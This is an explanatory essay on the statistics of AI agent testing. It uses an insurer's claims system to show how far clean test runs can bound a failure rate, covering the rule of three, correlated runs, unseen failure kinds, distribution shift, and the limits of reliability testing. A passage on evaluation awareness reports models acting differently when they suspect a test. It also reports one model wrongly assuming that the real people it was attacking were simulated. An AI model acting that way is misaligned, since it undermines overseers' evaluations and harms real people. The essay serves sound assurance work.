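After following this plan and correcting the faults it reveals, the insurer might put 3,000 ordinary claims through the finished system and see no wrong payments. This would make a high failure rate implausible, but it would not show that the rate is zero, because the sample could easily have missed a rare failure. Statisticians can calculate the highest failure rate that remains plausible, provided that the runs are independent of each other and the test claims resemble those the system will handle in use.

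### The rule of three

If each claim fails with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that *n* claims all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A system that failed at that rate would make 20 wrong payments a year if it handled 20,000 claims a year. An insurer with 20,000 claims a day could make 20 wrong payments every day after the same clean test.

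The 95% means that if a company tested 100 systems that each fail on 1 claim in 1,000, about five would get through 3,000 runs without a failure. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of being good. If the company repeats the whole test until one set comes out clean, a system with that failure rate has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A report should therefore mention every attempt.

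Clean tests can show a lot about fairly common failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the exact form of the bound to certify AI policies, needs about 45 clean runs to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 5%. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 299 clean prompts are enough to show that the rate is at most 1% with the usual 95% confidence, and some existing benchmarks are larger.

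The insurer states in its safety case that fewer than 5 in 1,000 claims end in a wrong payment, and 600 clean runs would support that. But a system with a true rate of 2 in 1,000, as in the safety case's calculation, would get through 600 runs without a failure only 30% of the time. A larger test can allow for some failures. With eight wrong payments in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the rate is 4.8 in 1,000, which still supports the insurer's statement. A system with a true rate of 2 in 1,000 would have eight or fewer wrong payments about 85% of the time.

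The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events if it reports none, as well as how many patients it included and for how long. If the insurer's checks find only 60% of wrong payments, 3,000 clean runs give the same information as 1,800 perfectly checked ones, and the bound rises to 1 in 600.

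### When runs repeat one another

The 3,000 runs might consist of 100 scenarios that the insurer ran 30 times each. If each scenario always has the same outcome, the 29 repeats add nothing, and the insurer has only 100 independent observations. The bound is then 3/100, or 3%, which is 30 times the bound for 3,000 independent runs.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates two sources of variation in test results: some tasks are harder than others, and an agent may behave inconsistently on the same task. Repeating a scenario gives information only about the inconsistency. If each scenario runs *m* times and the outcomes within a scenario have correlation ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

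*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges. For 3,000 runs in groups of 30, it gives the following bounds.

| Correlation within a scenario | Independent runs that 3,000 are worth | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.55% |
| 0.9 | 111 | 2.71% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.00% |

High correlations are common. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.896, so the whole benchmark gave only about as much information as 130 independent questions. On the main benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

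A clean set of tests also gives no data from which to estimate how strongly the results are correlated. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, found no harm from 10,249 treatments of 2,424 children. The treatments were not independent, because a child who reacts badly once may do so every time. With no recorded reactions, the researchers calculated the upper bound on the rate of harm for three possible values of the correlation. The bound rose from 0.035% with no correlation to 0.148% with perfect correlation. The lower figure matches the 8,548 treatments after which staff reached a parent, not the full 10,249.

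Without any failures, the insurer also could not estimate a correlation, so it should count scenarios, not runs. Using 3,000 different claims once each would be better still, but repeats are still useful for finding out whether a scenario that looks dangerous fails occasionally. To be independent, the claims must differ in more than wording. If a language model writes 3,000 claims from 100 outlines, the insurer may again have little more than 100 observations.

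### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the overall failure rate but does not show whether the insurer has found most of the ways its system can fail. While breaking Enigma codes, Alan Turing devised an estimate that addresses this question, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Before the 3,000 ordinary claims, the insurer might have carried out a separate campaign of 3,000 runs with injected faults. In that campaign, it found six kinds of failure, each exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new kind is

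kinds seen exactly once / runs = 6 / 3,000 = 0.2%, or 1 in 500.

The reason is that any of the 3,000 runs could have come last. A run in that position would have shown something new only if its kind of failure appeared in no other run, which is true of six runs. The next run should therefore have about a six in 3,000 chance of showing a new kind of failure. If the campaign had instead found each of the six kinds ten times, the estimate would be zero, because 60 failures of only six kinds suggest that few other kinds are common under those conditions.

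The estimate is uncertain because it is based on a count of only six. A rough upper limit for that count is 12, which would make the chance 1 in 250. Mathematical guarantees that hold for any mixture of failures, such as those in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), allow errors of several percentage points after 3,000 runs, so they are too imprecise to bound a chance this small. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. If the engineers treat "paid twice after a timeout" and "paid twice after a refusal" as separate kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once, and the estimate will be higher.

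Above all, the 0.2% applies only to runs with the same mix of injected faults. *STADS* (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs, and limited its conclusions to errors that the generator could reach. If new kinds of failure also appeared in 0.2% of runs on ordinary claims, the insurer would see 3,000 clean runs only about once in 400 attempts. If both sets of runs had used the same mix of claims, the engineers would need to find out why one was clean.

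The insurer can apply similar reasoning to situations as well as failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a system's future work will fall into situations for which there is too little data or none. The insurer could send claims in those situations to its staff until it had tested more of them.

### When use stops resembling the tests

Both calculations assume that the claims in use come from the same mix as the test claims and that the same system handles them.

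**New counterparties** change the mix. Suppose one claim in ten comes through an AI assistant, and the 3,000 test claims all came from people. The bound of 0.1% then applies to nine-tenths of the work, and the test sets no limit at all for the rest. If 5% of the assistants' claims went wrong, the overall rate could be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

which is more than the safety case allows. If 300 of the test claims had come through assistants without a failure, the insurer could bound that group at 1%, though only for the assistants it used.

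**Model updates** change the system, so strictly speaking the count of clean runs restarts at zero with every new version, because the statistics don't link one version's failure rate to another's. The insurer therefore needs a provider that lets it stay on a fixed version.

**Memory** changes the system more slowly. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' task success fell by 42%, typically starting to decline after 73 interactions. A test that clears the memory after each claim would never reach that point. But if the insurer lets the claims file grow, the runs are no longer independent, because one bad note can affect all the claims after it. Six simulated weeks, or about 2,400 claims, may count as only one observation of how a file develops. To show that fewer than 5% of such histories go wrong, the insurer would need 60 clean ones, or 144,000 claims. At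 ten minutes a claim, this would take 1,000 days on one machine.

The insurer can avoid much of this work by making the system in use more like the one in the tests. If its software shows agents only the record of the claim they are handling, notes on earlier claims cannot affect new ones. But the agents would also lose useful information, such as a warning that there have been three claims from the same address this year.

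**Suspicion of being tested** can make an agent behave differently in a test even if the claims and the configuration are identical. Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked suspicion of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this affects behaviour. An agent that suspects a test may also behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, often reasoned, without good grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated.

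Burst-pipe claims probably look less like a test than the situations in Anthropic's audits, so the insurer's agents may suspect a test less often. But if they suspected one in 90% of the 3,000 runs, only 300 runs would show how they act when they don't suspect a test, and those runs alone would give a bound of 1%. The insurer could use real past claims to make its tests harder to recognise, then compare the agents' decisions in the tests with those on similar claims in the pilot.

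### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

More runs lower the bound, but the number required soon becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the computer would fail about once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

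Butler and Finelli then examined several ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement in the failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

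Another approach is to combine several versions of a program, but testers would have to confirm that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. If testers ran the system for 100 years, they would probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions fail independently, and so underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

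Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test very quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after about 1.3 years of testing. The insurer's system is slow in this sense, but each test takes minutes because the language models read and write a lot of text.

| Failure rate to rule out | Independent clean runs | Time on one machine at ten minutes a run |
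|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 600 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 57 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 57,000 years |

With 1,000 machines, the insurer could complete 3 million runs in three weeks. But the insurer would need 150 years to receive that many real claims, so it would have to invent nearly all the claims used in the runs, and the result would depend on how realistic the invented claims were.

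*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers other kinds of evidence as well and reaches a similar conclusion. Testing, extrapolation from repairs, redundancy and good engineering practice can each support a limited claim about dependability. Together they support a stronger claim, but it can still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

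Other writers often credit the paper with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that checks the results is correct. For the insurer, a fault in the code that compares payments with the correct amounts could make all 3 million runs look clean.

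### How aircraft get certified anyway

One objection is that regulators certify airliners although nobody has tested their software for a million years, and scheduled air travel is very safe. Littlewood and Strigini report that some people have used the 1993 argument to defend an aviation standard that did not require statistical proof. Others, whom they respect, think that putting probabilities on design faults wastes resources and tempts engineers to deceive themselves.

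The objection is right that approval need not wait for statistical proof, and that testing is only part of the evidence. Regulators also consider how engineers designed and checked the software, and they monitor aircraft in service. But this does not show that a new model of aircraft is as safe as its certificate says on its first day. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a hypothetical example. If 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but 10% are much worse and have one on every hundredth flight, a passenger on a new model accepts a risk of up to

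0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000.

Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis was wrong. Safe flights reduce the risk quickly, because a bad aircraft model would soon have an accident. On Strigini's figures, the risk of an accident on the next flight falls to about 1 in 135,000 after 500 safe flights.

A backup argument also helps. If engineers can show that even a bad model would have an accident on at most one flight in 10,000, the initial risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Similarly, the insurer's payment register stops its agents from paying more than £5,000 on any claim, even if everything the insurer believes about those agents is wrong.

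The insurer has more trouble building up experience than an airline, which can fly the same certified design for years. A full year without a wrong payment would bound the rate of wrong payments at 0.015%, provided that staff would have noticed one. But if the insurer changes its base model every three months, no version handles more than about 5,000 claims, and the bound never falls below 0.06%. The insurer could keep the same model for longer, but it would miss improvements.

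### A documentation entry the insurer could defend

A result of "0% failures" means little without knowing what was counted and how the figure was rounded. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports and found that they measured different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. A reader who treated both as counts of independent trials would misjudge at least one of them. A published 0% may also have been rounded down, since ten failures in 3,000 runs is 0.3%.

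*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical certificates for AI agents. It warns that people may treat a certificate as an unconditional claim of safety, so it prints its assumptions next to its results. The insurer could do the same.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Household water-damage claims up to £5,000, from 1 January 2027 |
| Configuration | Four agents on fixed, listed model versions; prompt set 14; fixed-field handoffs; separate credentials; payment register; agents see only the current claim |
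| Runs | 3,000 different claims drawn at random from the past year, each run once; 300 submitted through three named AI assistants |
| Earlier attempts | One, on a previous configuration, which ended with a wrong payment |
| Failures seen | No wrong payments in these runs; six kinds of failure, once each, in 3,000 earlier runs with injected faults, all since corrected |
| Bound | At most 1.1 wrong payments per 1,000 claims, with 95% confidence, allowing for checks that found 47 of 50 planted errors |
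| New kinds of failure | About 1 run in 500 under the injected faults, before the corrections |
| Assumptions | New claims resemble last year's; at most one in ten comes through an AI assistant; agents act the same when they suspect a test, which the insurer has not established |
| Not covered | Other AI assistants; a winter surge in claims |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the configuration changes, a drift alarm goes off, assistants' share exceeds one in ten, or staff confirm more than ten wrong payments |

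The limit of ten wrong payments follows from the bound of 1.1 per 1,000 claims. The insurer handles about 5,000 claims in three months, so a system at the bound would make five or six wrong payments on average. It would make more than ten in only about one such period in 40, so an eleventh would be good evidence that the system is worse than the tests suggested. The insurer and its regulator still have to decide separately whether the bound is acceptable.

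A shorter entry, "Emergent behaviour fully characterised", would imply that the insurer knew every kind of failure, although its own campaign suggested that others remained. Readers also could not check from it whether the evidence covered the system now in use. An engineer who opens the file in April can see that the longer entry has expired, but the shorter one would still look valid even if the insurer had replaced every model since writing it.
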